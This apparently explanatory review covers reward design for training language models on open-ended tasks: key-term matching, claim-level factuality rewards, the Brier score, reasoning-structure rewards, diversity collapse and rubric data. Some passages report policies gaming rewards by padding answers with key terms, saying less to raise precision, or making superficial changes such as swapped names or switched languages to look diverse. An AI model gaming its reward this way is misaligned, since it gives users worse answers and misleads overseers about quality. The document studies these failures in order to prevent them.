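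On long answers, however, it did no better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the reference directly from the prompt. The model's reasoning also became very short and stayed that way. Adding a KL penalty or a reward for longer reasoning prevented this but lowered performance. One plausible explanation is that most of the words in a long reference don't depend on the reasoning. Working out a safe dose makes "150" more likely, but it doesn't help the model predict whether the reference uses "however" or "but".

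Besides reinforcing useful reasoning, the log-probability update has a second part that makes the reference answer more likely after whatever reasoning the policy has written, which is why the update resembles fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues object that if the reasoning ends in "7 apples" and the reference answer is 6, the update would teach the policy to write 6 anyway. VeriFree multiplies this part by the probability of the reference, so poor reasoning contributes little. This helps keep short answers consistent with the reasoning, but a long reference has such a low probability that the multiplication leaves almost nothing to learn from.

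A likelihood reward penalizes good answers that differ from the reference, because it doesn't evaluate the answer the policy would have written. Suppose the policy's reasoning leads to an excellent three-day plan for Rome that starts at the Vatican, while the reference starts at the Colosseum. The better the reasoning supports the Vatican plan, the less likely the reference becomes and the lower the reward.

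Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains from adding other correct answers as references, but they tested this on mathematics problems, where the alternatives are different ways to write the same result, such as 8/5 and 1.6. Their test doesn't show how much would be lost by omitting alternatives that are different plans. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured exact matches and the probability of the reference, and neither measure would credit a good plan of another kind.

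### Matching key terms in order

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), Jiang, Wang and colleagues take a small set of terms from the reference and ignore the rest of its wording. Before training, a language model lists the key points that an answer should cover and picks out the terms in the reference that express each one. These make up about 15% of the reference. During training, a program finds the terms in the policy's answer and computes, for each key point,

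score = length of the longest common subsequence / length of the longer list

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of terms that occurs in the same order in both texts. The content reward is the average over the key points. Suppose that one key point in the bicarbonate reference has the terms "150", "four hours" and "recheck":

- An answer with the three terms in that order scores 3/3, or 1.
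- An answer that mentions "recheck" before "four hours" scores 2/3.
- An answer that repeats the whole series three times scores 3/9.
- An answer that recommends a cautious first dose and another blood test, without using any of the terms, scores 0.

A style reward makes up the other half of the total. For each prompt, a language model writes short programs that check whether the answer resembles the reference in features such as length and formatting.

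Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 10,000 prompts and compared several rewards. The table gives averages over five tests of open-ended replies and instruction following. (One of the five is scored out of 10 and the others out of 100.)

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Imitating 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |
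| Reward for word overlap (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Reward from token probabilities (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Judge with a checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model (Skywork V2, 8B) | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Key terms and style | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The method did better than a strong reward model. Compared with random rewards, it added 0.7% to the time per training step, while the reward model added 8.3%. Most of its lead came from two tests of following explicit instructions. On the two tests that compare chat replies, the 7B model trained with the method scored only 0.8 and 1.4 points higher than the one trained with the reward model. A model trained to imitate ten times as many references, without any reinforcement learning, came close to the same average score.

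The results depended heavily on how the program counts terms. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the formula with the share of terms that appear anywhere in the answer, the 3B model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward. The policy had learned to write very long answers that mentioned as many of the terms as possible, much like the policies that padded their answers to meet more rubric criteria. The original formula both checks the order of the terms and lowers the score for repetition, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two prevented the padding.

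A reward based on key terms leaves the policy free to choose most of its wording, but it doesn't credit a correct paraphrase of a term or a sensible change of order. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by using three references per prompt and counting the best match for each key point, which added only 0.4 points to the 3B model's average. Extra references can supply other phrasings, but for a short story, the key terms would come from three stories other than the one the policy wrote.

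### Splitting an answer into claims

A developer can also check whether an answer's claims are true, whether or not the answer resembles a reference. A checker splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false, looks for evidence about each, and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports it. For example, "Give 150 milliequivalents over four hours, because correcting the whole deficit at once can be dangerous" contains a dose, a duration and a reason. Checking them separately matters because judges often give full credit to a compound statement when only part of it holds, as the rubric experiments showed.

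*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits the policy's reasoning into sentences and uses a language model to check whether the available evidence entails each one. The total reward combines the results of these checks with a reward for a correct final answer.

Asking a language model to rate the accuracy of a whole answer is faster than checking each claim, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a study from Meta, argues that even the best models are unreliable at such ratings because they also get facts wrong. A judge with access to external evidence can compare claims with it, but the evidence may be incomplete, so a claim that no source mentions may still be true.

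Checking every claim takes a lot of time and computation. With 16 rollouts per prompt and 20 claims in each, one prompt needs 320 checks, each of which may require a search. According to the Meta study, existing methods are too slow to supply rewards during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) saves time by preparing a factual checklist for every prompt in advance. It also scores answers with a preference reward model to keep them readable, and penalizes excessive length.

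### Why accuracy alone rewards saying little

The obvious reward is precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct. If one answer makes five claims and all are correct, its precision is 100%. If another makes 20 and 18 are correct, its precision is 90%. Training would reinforce the first answer, even though the second contains more than three times as many correct facts. If the group had only these two rollouts, GRPO would give them advantages of 1 and −1.

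In general, adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be correct than the average claim already there. If all five claims in an answer are correct, adding another can't raise its precision. The safest policy is therefore to make one claim that is certainly true. The Meta study reports that, for this reason, earlier work on factual accuracy often produced shorter and less detailed answers.

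Rewarding the number of correct claims instead would encourage padding, and an answer can score well on either measure without addressing the question. The study describes a very detailed, highly precise answer that had little to do with the user's question. It therefore proposes a reward that balances precision with detail and relevance.

In a simplified version, precision is the share of claims that are correct, detail is the number of correct claims divided by 20, and a judge scores relevance as 1 or 0.

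| Answer | Precision | Detail | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 claims correct, answers the question | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 18 of 20 correct, answers the question | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 2.80 |
| 20 of 40 correct, answers the question | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 20 of 20 correct, about something else | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The sum of the precision, detail and relevance scores ranks the answer with 18 correct claims out of 20 first. Without the detail score, the five-claim answer would rank first. Without relevance, the irrelevant answer would, and without precision, the answer with 20 false claims would. The relevance score again depends on a judge, including any bias it has about length or tone, though the judge now answers a narrower question.

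These measures also count every claim equally. If one of the two errors in the second answer is a recommendation to give the full 780 milliequivalents, the answer still scores 2.80. When answers get longer but their error rate stays the same, the number of errors grows while precision doesn't change, as roughly happened in Scale AI's medical experiment.

Subtracting a penalty for each false claim discourages the policy from adding claims that are likely to be wrong. If a correct claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 2, an answer with five correct claims scores 5, and an answer with 18 correct claims and 2 false ones scores 14. Adding a claim then raises the expected score if the claim has more than a two-thirds chance of being correct. With a penalty of 9, that threshold rises to 90%, and the 20-claim answer scores zero. A developer can therefore use the penalty to set how confident the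 policy should be before it states something. In medicine, though, a possibility well below the threshold may still be worth mentioning, as long as the answer makes clear how uncertain it is.

### Scoring stated confidence

A policy can attach a probability to a claim, for example "I'm 70% sure that this medicine is safe for children." The reward should then encourage it to give the probability it actually has reason to believe. A scoring rule that does this is called proper, and the best-known one is the Brier score:

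penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose claims of a certain kind are true 70% of the time. The expected penalties are:

- for stating 70%, 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- for stating 100%, 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30
- for stating 50%, 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.25

The honest answer has the lowest expected penalty for any true rate q, because the derivative of that penalty with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p equals q. This depends on squaring the error. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and o, and q were 70%, stating 70% would give an average penalty of 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, so training would push the policy to state 100% for everything that is more likely true than not.

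Applying the rule to a long answer requires a probability for each claim and a verdict on whether it is true, so the claim checker is still necessary. The rule can also still favor short answers. Five correct claims stated with certainty have an average penalty of zero. Twenty claims stated at 90% confidence, of which 18 are correct, have an average penalty of (18 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81)/20 = 0.09, which is a worse score even though the stated confidence exactly matches the accuracy.

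Giving 0.25 points for every claim before subtracting the penalty reverses the ranking, so the five-claim answer scores 1.25 and the 20-claim answer scores 3.2. But a claim honestly stated at 10% then gets as many points on average as one stated at 90%, so the policy could collect points by listing claims that are almost certainly false and giving them low probabilities. To prevent this, a developer would need to reward only claims that help answer the question, which again requires judging relevance.

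A proper scoring rule avoids the bias against expressions of doubt found in preference reward models. Under the Brier score, a policy earns the highest expected reward when its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### Scoring the shape of the reasoning

Some methods use neither references nor evidence and take the reward from the policy's own reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the way the steps connect. Their program divides the reasoning into steps and groups similar steps together, so that calculations might form one group and checks another. It then draws a graph with a point for each group and a line between two groups whenever a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

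reward = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

C measures how often two groups that both connect to a third also connect to each other. L is the average number of lines on the shortest path between two groups. The idea comes from studies of reasoning models in which correct answers tended to come with graphs that had high C and low L.

Suppose the reasoning goes from planning to calculating to checking and stops. Planning and checking don't connect, so C is 0. The three distances are 1, 1 and 2, so L is 4/3 and the reward is 0.43. If the policy adds another planning step at the end, all three groups connect to each other, C and L are both 1, and the reward is 1. The content of the extra step makes no difference as long as the program groups it with planning.

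Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 3,300 open-ended prompts. Its score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, rose from 29.9 to 40.3 with PPO and to 39.0 with GRPO. DPO on human preference labels reached only 30.3. The trained models also wrote shorter responses, so the gain didn't come from longer answers.

The size of the improvement depends on the judge. The GRPO model gained 9.1 points with GPT-4o as the judge, 5.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.8 with Claude 5 Sonnet, though the scales differ somewhat between judges. The largest improvements with PPO were in coding (15.3 points) and mathematics (11.4), where answers are easiest to check by other means. The improvements were smaller in creative tasks (6.0) and in information and advice (4.8).

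It is unclear what the reward measures. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues sampled 256 responses per problem from the untrained model and picked the one with the highest structure reward. The picked responses were correct 50% of the time, compared with about 23% for responses picked at random, so the graph carries information about correctness in mathematics. They also found few responses in which every group connected to every other, a pattern that would suggest a policy was gaming the formula. They acknowledge that neither test shows that the written reasoning is sound or that it produced the answer.

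The paper has no comparable test for open-ended prompts, where a response could move neatly between planning, calculation and checking and still recommend a dangerous dose. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues warn that rewards become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence, and this reward relies on none. The experiments also don't include a model trained simply to write shorter responses, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better-connected reasoning and how much from brevity.

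## Keeping a range of answers when one score is maximized

A likelihood reward can penalize a good travel plan because the reference describes a different one. But even a reward that scores every good plan fairly can train a policy to give nearly the same plan every time it is sampled. Researchers call this diversity collapse or mode collapse.

### Why the top score takes everything

Suppose a policy can open a story in three ways, with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, and a judge scores the openings 0.80, 0.79 and 0.79. The expected reward, the sum of each probability times its score, is 0.793. Each percentage point of probability moved to the first opening adds 0.0001, so the reward is highest, at 0.80, when that opening has all the probability. The reward has then risen by only 0.007, and the policy no longer produces the other two good openings. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed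 as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the objective without a penalty as a search for the single highest-scoring text.

When several answers earn exactly the same reward, any mixture of them has the same expected reward, but training can still leave a model giving only one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that this happens in a simplified setting with GRPO and no KL penalty. The updates favour answers that are already more probable, so a lead that arose by chance keeps growing.

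As in the earlier sycophancy example, with a KL penalty each answer's optimal probability is proportional to p₀ × e^(r/β), where p₀ is the answer's starting probability.

| Opening | Reward | Start | No penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 30% | 100% | 32.1% | 99.99% |
| Second | 0.79 | 60% | 0% | 58.2% | 0.009% |
| Third | 0.79 | 10% | 0% | 9.7% | 0.002% |

The gap of 0.01 multiplies the first opening's odds against either of the others by e^(0.01/β), which is 1.1 when β is 0.1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.001. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) concludes that collapse is the correct solution of the usual objective when β is small, whichever algorithm optimizes it. The penalty also never evens out the odds between equally good openings, so the second stays six times as likely as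 the third at every β.

A larger β preserves more variety but limits improvement. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty lowers training accuracy and can hinder learning when the starting model is weak.

A user loses nothing when a model always gives the one correct answer to a sum. But a score gap of 0.01 between two story openings is probably smaller than the judge's error, and readers differ in which opening they like. A writer who asks for ten openings and gets the same one ten times loses most of the value of asking.

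### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They gave 100 of the requests to more than 70 language models and sampled 50 responses per request from each. To measure how similar the responses were, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

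Across the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success.

The study used pairs of responses to different requests as its baseline, and these score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that this baseline is low, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Using the study's responses, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between same-request answers with different ideas, and 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The study's same-request pairs as a whole exceeded 0.8 two to three times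 as often, so shared topic and format explain only part of the similarity.

Counts of ideas are easier to interpret. In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their responses appeared to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the original responses, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. In their new sample from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used the river. The responses were strongly concentrated, but time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

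Neither paper shows that models vary less than people do. People have long used the river as a metaphor, and they might choose it just as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that responses can also vary more than the target distribution does, depending on the model and dataset.

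### A taste for the familiar, or the optimizer

One explanation blames the preferences behind the reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators prefer text that feels familiar, and model the reward as

r = true quality + α × ln p₀

Here p₀ is the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gives the response. In 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct, the more probable response tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. But equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, so part of α may reflect real differences in quality.

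Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy raises p₀ to the power 1 + α/β. If all three openings were equally good and α equalled β, the power would be 2, and starting probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% would become 20%, 78% and 2%. Without the bias, they would stay the same. Because the effect depends on the ratio of α to β, even a slight bias can cause collapse when optimization is strong (a small β), and a strong bias has little effect when optimization is weak enough. The collapse therefore can't be split into a fixed share caused by taste and another caused by optimization.

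A third source is the text that a model imitates before reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the variety of answers from 7-billion-parameter checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
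|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version, which learned from the output of just two teacher models, lost most of its variety before any reward was used. Imitation can also spread specific habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work that traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

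The optimizer may still be a cause of lost diversity despite the small loss in the last row, because those runs had no reward for good fiction. Their stories beat the base model's only about half the time. On school mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers and annotators' taste played no part in the reward, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct version.

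Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. The fully trained Think and Instruct models beat the base model in more than 97% of story comparisons, although their stories were about 63% less diverse in meaning. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers on one set of programming tasks, just 38% of the drop in diversity remained. The rest came from the models making fewer different mistakes.

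### Putting variety into the reward

The most direct remedy is to pay for difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called DARLING:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts of a prompt.
2. A reward model scores the quality of each.
3. A classifier trained on human labels decides, for every pair, whether the two say essentially the same thing.
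4. A rollout's diversity is the share of the other rollouts that differ from it.
5. The reward is quality multiplied by diversity.

In the paper's example, two of four jokes about programming rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so it gets a diversity score of 2/3. The remaining two jokes each get 1. If all four have a quality of 0.9, each "bug" joke gets a reward of 0.6 and each of the others gets 0.9.

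Multiplying a response's quality and diversity scores protects quality better than adding them. Suppose seven rollouts tell the same good joke (quality 0.9, diversity 1/7) and the eighth is nonsense (quality 0.1, diversity 1). Adding the scores gives each copy of the joke 1.04 and the nonsense 1.10, so training reinforces the nonsense. Multiplying them gives 0.13 and 0.10, which narrowly favors the joke. But nonsense with a quality of 0.2 would score higher than the joke under either rule.

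Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 real user prompts. The table includes *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), an earlier method that applies DPO to pairs of answers, each containing the most unusual good answer and the least unusual poor one. The last column shows the number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
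|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 54.4 | 4.34 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.2 | 69.2 | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity (DARLING) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Quality-only GRPO more than halved the number of distinct answers, and DARLING restored it. DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that magnifies scoring noise. That change alone accounts for more than half of DARLING's quality lead on AlpacaEval and nearly all of it on creative writing. The variety result also has a weakness, because the classifier behind DARLING's diversity reward was trained on the same human labels as the one in NoveltyBench. The pattern was similar with a 70-billion-parameter model, where DARLING scored 80.4 on AlpacaEval against 73.3 for GRPO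 and gave 4.26 distinct answers against 2.31.

### Variation that is only on the surface

A diversity score is also a proxy, and a policy can raise it with superficial changes. Changing a character's name from Elara to Mira, for example, makes two texts differ even if they tell the same story. Measures based on wording are the easiest to raise this way. In the Olmo 3 experiments, the variety of wording in the Think model's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over training, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

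Li and colleagues tried rewarding each rollout for its wording, using the share of its four-word sequences that no other rollout contains. On chat prompts, the trained policy averaged only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics, the policy learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was, and its average accuracy was lower than with ordinary GRPO.

The classifier in DARLING compares meaning, which blocks this trick but not all others. In one example, a user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets and told the model not to explain its choice. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The DARLING model recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but a shopper would probably count them as the same answer.

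More recent methods define variety more narrowly. In *RISE-RL* (2026), the judge compares two sets of answers and is instructed to give no credit for swapped names, places or synonyms, or for answers that are incoherent or ignore the prompt. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite training examples, first discards invalid rewrites and then rewards each remaining one for how much variety it adds to the set, so near-copies earn little and off-topic rewrites get no credit for being different. Both methods rely on a model to judge whether answers are valid and really different, so the policy can still exploit that model's mistakes.

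### Scoring a set, or changing the target

Another approach derives variety from uncertainty about what the user wants. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single reward function with a distribution over reward functions and has the policy choose sets of answers. Suppose half of all readers score a mysterious opening 0.9 and a funny one 0.5, and the other half do the reverse. Each opening averages 0.7, so rewarding answers individually gives a mixture no advantage. If readers pick their favourite from two openings, two mysterious ones still average 0.7, but one of each averages 0.9. The developer doesn't need to add a separate bonus for variety, but does have to know roughly how tastes vary.

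GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the reward so that all good answers become equally likely. Under the KL formula, two answers are equally likely when their values of r + β × ln p₀ are equal. With β at 0.1, the third opening in the earlier example needs an extra reward of 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.1), or 0.18, to match the second, and the first needs about 0.06. All three then have a probability of one third. The method adjusts the reward only for answers it classes as good, so a developer has to set the threshold. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality on language tasks and in molecule design.

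*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. The three openings would get 33.6%, 33.2% and 33.2%. But an opening that scored 0.40 would appear half as often as one that scored 0.80, which may be too often for a weak answer.

### Changing only how answers are drawn

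A developer can also change how responses are sampled without retraining the model. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely tokens to the model's confidence, but 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that human ratings show no gain in variety from min-p, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

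Changing the prompt increases diversity more. Verbalized Sampling prompts the model for several answers, such as five jokes, and a probability for each. In creative writing, this raised measured diversity to 1.6–2.1 times its usual level. With an ordinary prompt, the diversity of poems from Tulu 3's 70B model fell from 45.4% for the base model to 10.8% after DPO, but with Verbalized Sampling it stayed near 30%.

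Most of the benefit of Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for several answers at once. People rated how different the jokes in a pair were on a scale from 1 to 4. Ordinary prompts scored 1.83, a plain request for a list 2.93 and Verbalized Sampling 3.01. Its advantage over a list was larger for stories (3.06 to 2.76) and poems (2.39 to 2.07). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested GPT-4o on simple questions with many correct answers. In up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct ones when it was only asked for all of them and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities.

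Asking a model for a list of answers helps because a model can describe a range of answers better than it can sample from that range. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that more than 94% of calls returned the same option on prompts where every option should be equally likely. A program can instead prompt the model for a list of the options and then pick one at random.

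Simply asking for originality has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. One measure of the embeddings' spread more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that rise could be due to chance.

### Where variety doesn't belong

A developer has good reason to reward variety in fiction, names and brainstorming, but the same reward can be dangerous for the bicarbonate question. Suppose seven of eight rollouts recommend the cautious dose and have a quality of 0.9, while one recommends the full 780 milliequivalents and has a quality of 0.2. If the classifier treats the seven as equivalent, DARLING's formula gives each of them a reward of 0.13 and the dangerous one 0.2. Training then reinforces the dangerous dose because it is unusual. Setting the quality of unsafe answers to zero prevents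 this, but leaving out the diversity term for such prompts is simpler.

Rewarding variety during training can help even when a problem has one correct answer. On competition mathematics, DARLING raised single-attempt accuracy over GRPO by 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. Wrong solutions earned zero however unusual they were, so the bonus for variety went only to different ways of reaching the correct answer.

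Many open-ended requests need variety in some parts of the answer and consistency in others. A parent looking after a child with a fever might welcome different suggestions for passing the afternoon, but the model should give the same maximum dose of paracetamol every time.

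## Prompts, preferences and rubrics as training data

Rewards, including those for variety, help on some prompts and not on others. A policy learns only from its answers to the training prompts, so a reward model that scores advice accurately has little effect if no prompt asks for advice. Most rewards also need their own data, such as preference pairs for a reward model or a rubric for every prompt.

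### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Yin and colleagues designed their experiment to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the reward. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics, questions from many academic fields ("web questions"), chat requests or a mixture of these. The reward came from either a verifier or the 8B Skywork V2 reward model.

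MATH500 is a set of competition problems, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores control for length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
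| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The runs' mathematics scores were within about two points of each other, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. Scores for open-ended replies varied much more. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat run scored 31.3 points higher than the mathematics run with a verifier, and 26.9 of those points came from switching from mathematics to chat prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points with mathematics prompts and 12.7 with web questions. No run could combine chat prompts with a verifier, because those prompts have no reference answer.

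AlpacaEval 2 scores also rose with the number of chat prompts, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000. But every run made 15 passes through its data, so runs with more prompts also had more updates. After 40 updates, the run with 5,000 prompts scored only 45.1, about the same as the run with 3,000 prompts after 30 updates. Much of the apparent benefit of more prompts may therefore come from longer training.

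The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Before training, the model hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics with a verifier, so part of every gain came from learning to finish an answer. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, using the reward model on mathematics prompts added 6.6 points, and switching to chat prompts added only another 5.2. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the three runs it graded in the same order, but the 31.3-point gap was only 13.0 points in its scores. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, and no people graded the replies.

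### What the datasets contain

Requests from real users are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues' WildChat-1M and Zheng and colleagues' LMSYS-Chat-1M each hold about a million conversations between people and chatbots. These datasets record what people ask for but don't include checked answers.

Many of the prompts in a chat dataset may not come from real chat users. Yin and colleagues took their chat prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset by Cui and colleagues. About 32% of these prompts came from ShareGPT, which contains conversations that ChatGPT users shared. Another 34% came from FLAN, which turns older language-processing tasks into instructions, and 31% came from two sets written largely by language models.

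UltraFeedback's preference labels are cheap because they come from a language model. The Skywork developers combined human and automatic labelling to reach 26 million pairs. Sets labelled entirely by experts are much smaller. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Sixteen people with at least a master's degree labelled the pairs, and three of them judged each one.

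Rubrics written by experts are also scarce. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides expert rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers in chat, coding, science and other areas. Synthetic sets can be far larger. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the carmaker Li Auto, pairs about 110,000 prompts with rubrics that language models wrote. Medicine and science each make up 27% of that set.

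### Writing criteria from good answers

A model that sees only the prompt tends to write generic criteria. Gunjal and colleagues therefore gave the rubric writer a reference answer, and Li and colleagues extend this approach in three steps:

1. A model drafts criteria while looking at a response to the prompt and a list of principles for good rubrics.
2. Other models write their own drafts, and a further call merges them, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
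3. A model studies two of the best responses and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. For a programming task, "Is the code correct?" might become a check on how the code handles unusual inputs and how fast it runs.

The last step is meant to keep strong policies from meeting every criterion. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored about 0.6 on average.

To test the rubrics, Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the medical questions of Gunjal and colleagues. It reached 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with newly generated ones. The comparison doesn't show which step in generating the rubrics helped, and some of the gain may come from using newer models to write them. RubricHub's medical rubrics also average more than 30 criteria, compared with 7.5 in the original set. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics too, so part of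 the gain may come from answers that simply cover more points.

### Learning criteria from preferences

A preference pair shows which answer someone chose but not why. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a language model propose a rubric of criteria that distinguish the chosen answer from the rejected one, then keeps the rubric only if applying it also favors the chosen answer.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train two models together, a rubric writer and a judge. The writer generates a rubric from the prompt alone. The judge then uses the rubric to choose between two answers, and both models receive a reward when the choice matches the preference label. Training alternates between updating the judge while the writer stays fixed and updating the writer while the judge stays fixed.

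In one test, the question is whether a thumb war is violent, and one answer discusses armed conflict. A judge trained without rubrics chose that answer, and another judge reached no decision. The trained rubric writer wrote a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars, and its judge chose correctly. Accuracy averaged 74.8% over ten such tests, compared with 70.1% for an earlier version that only imitated examples. Training the writer before the judge reduced accuracy to 72.4%, probably because an unreliable judge gives the writer poor feedback.

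Xu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using these rubrics and judgments as the reward. Its average score on tests of instruction following and chat rose from 46.8 to 55.4. The score was 52.3 when the reward came from a judge that reasons without this kind of rubric.

This training rewards any criterion that helps predict the label. If annotators tend to choose longer answers, the rubric writer can learn to include criteria such as "comprehensive coverage", and the rubric will then have the same length bias. The developer can at least read the criterion, whereas the same bias in a reward model is hidden in its weights.

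Lv and colleagues used their expert labels to train a model to write rubrics for research reports. A rubric earns 1 point if it gives the experts' preferred report the higher score and loses 1 point otherwise. Smaller parts of the reward depend on a language model's evaluation of the rubric and on correct formatting.

They then trained the same research model with different rubrics. Before this training, the model scored 41.8 on DeepResearch Bench, where language models grade reports.

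| Source of the rubrics | Agreement with experts | Research model's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| People, one general rubric for all reports | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Smaller model that imitates GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Smaller model trained on expert preferences | 65.7% | 49.3 |

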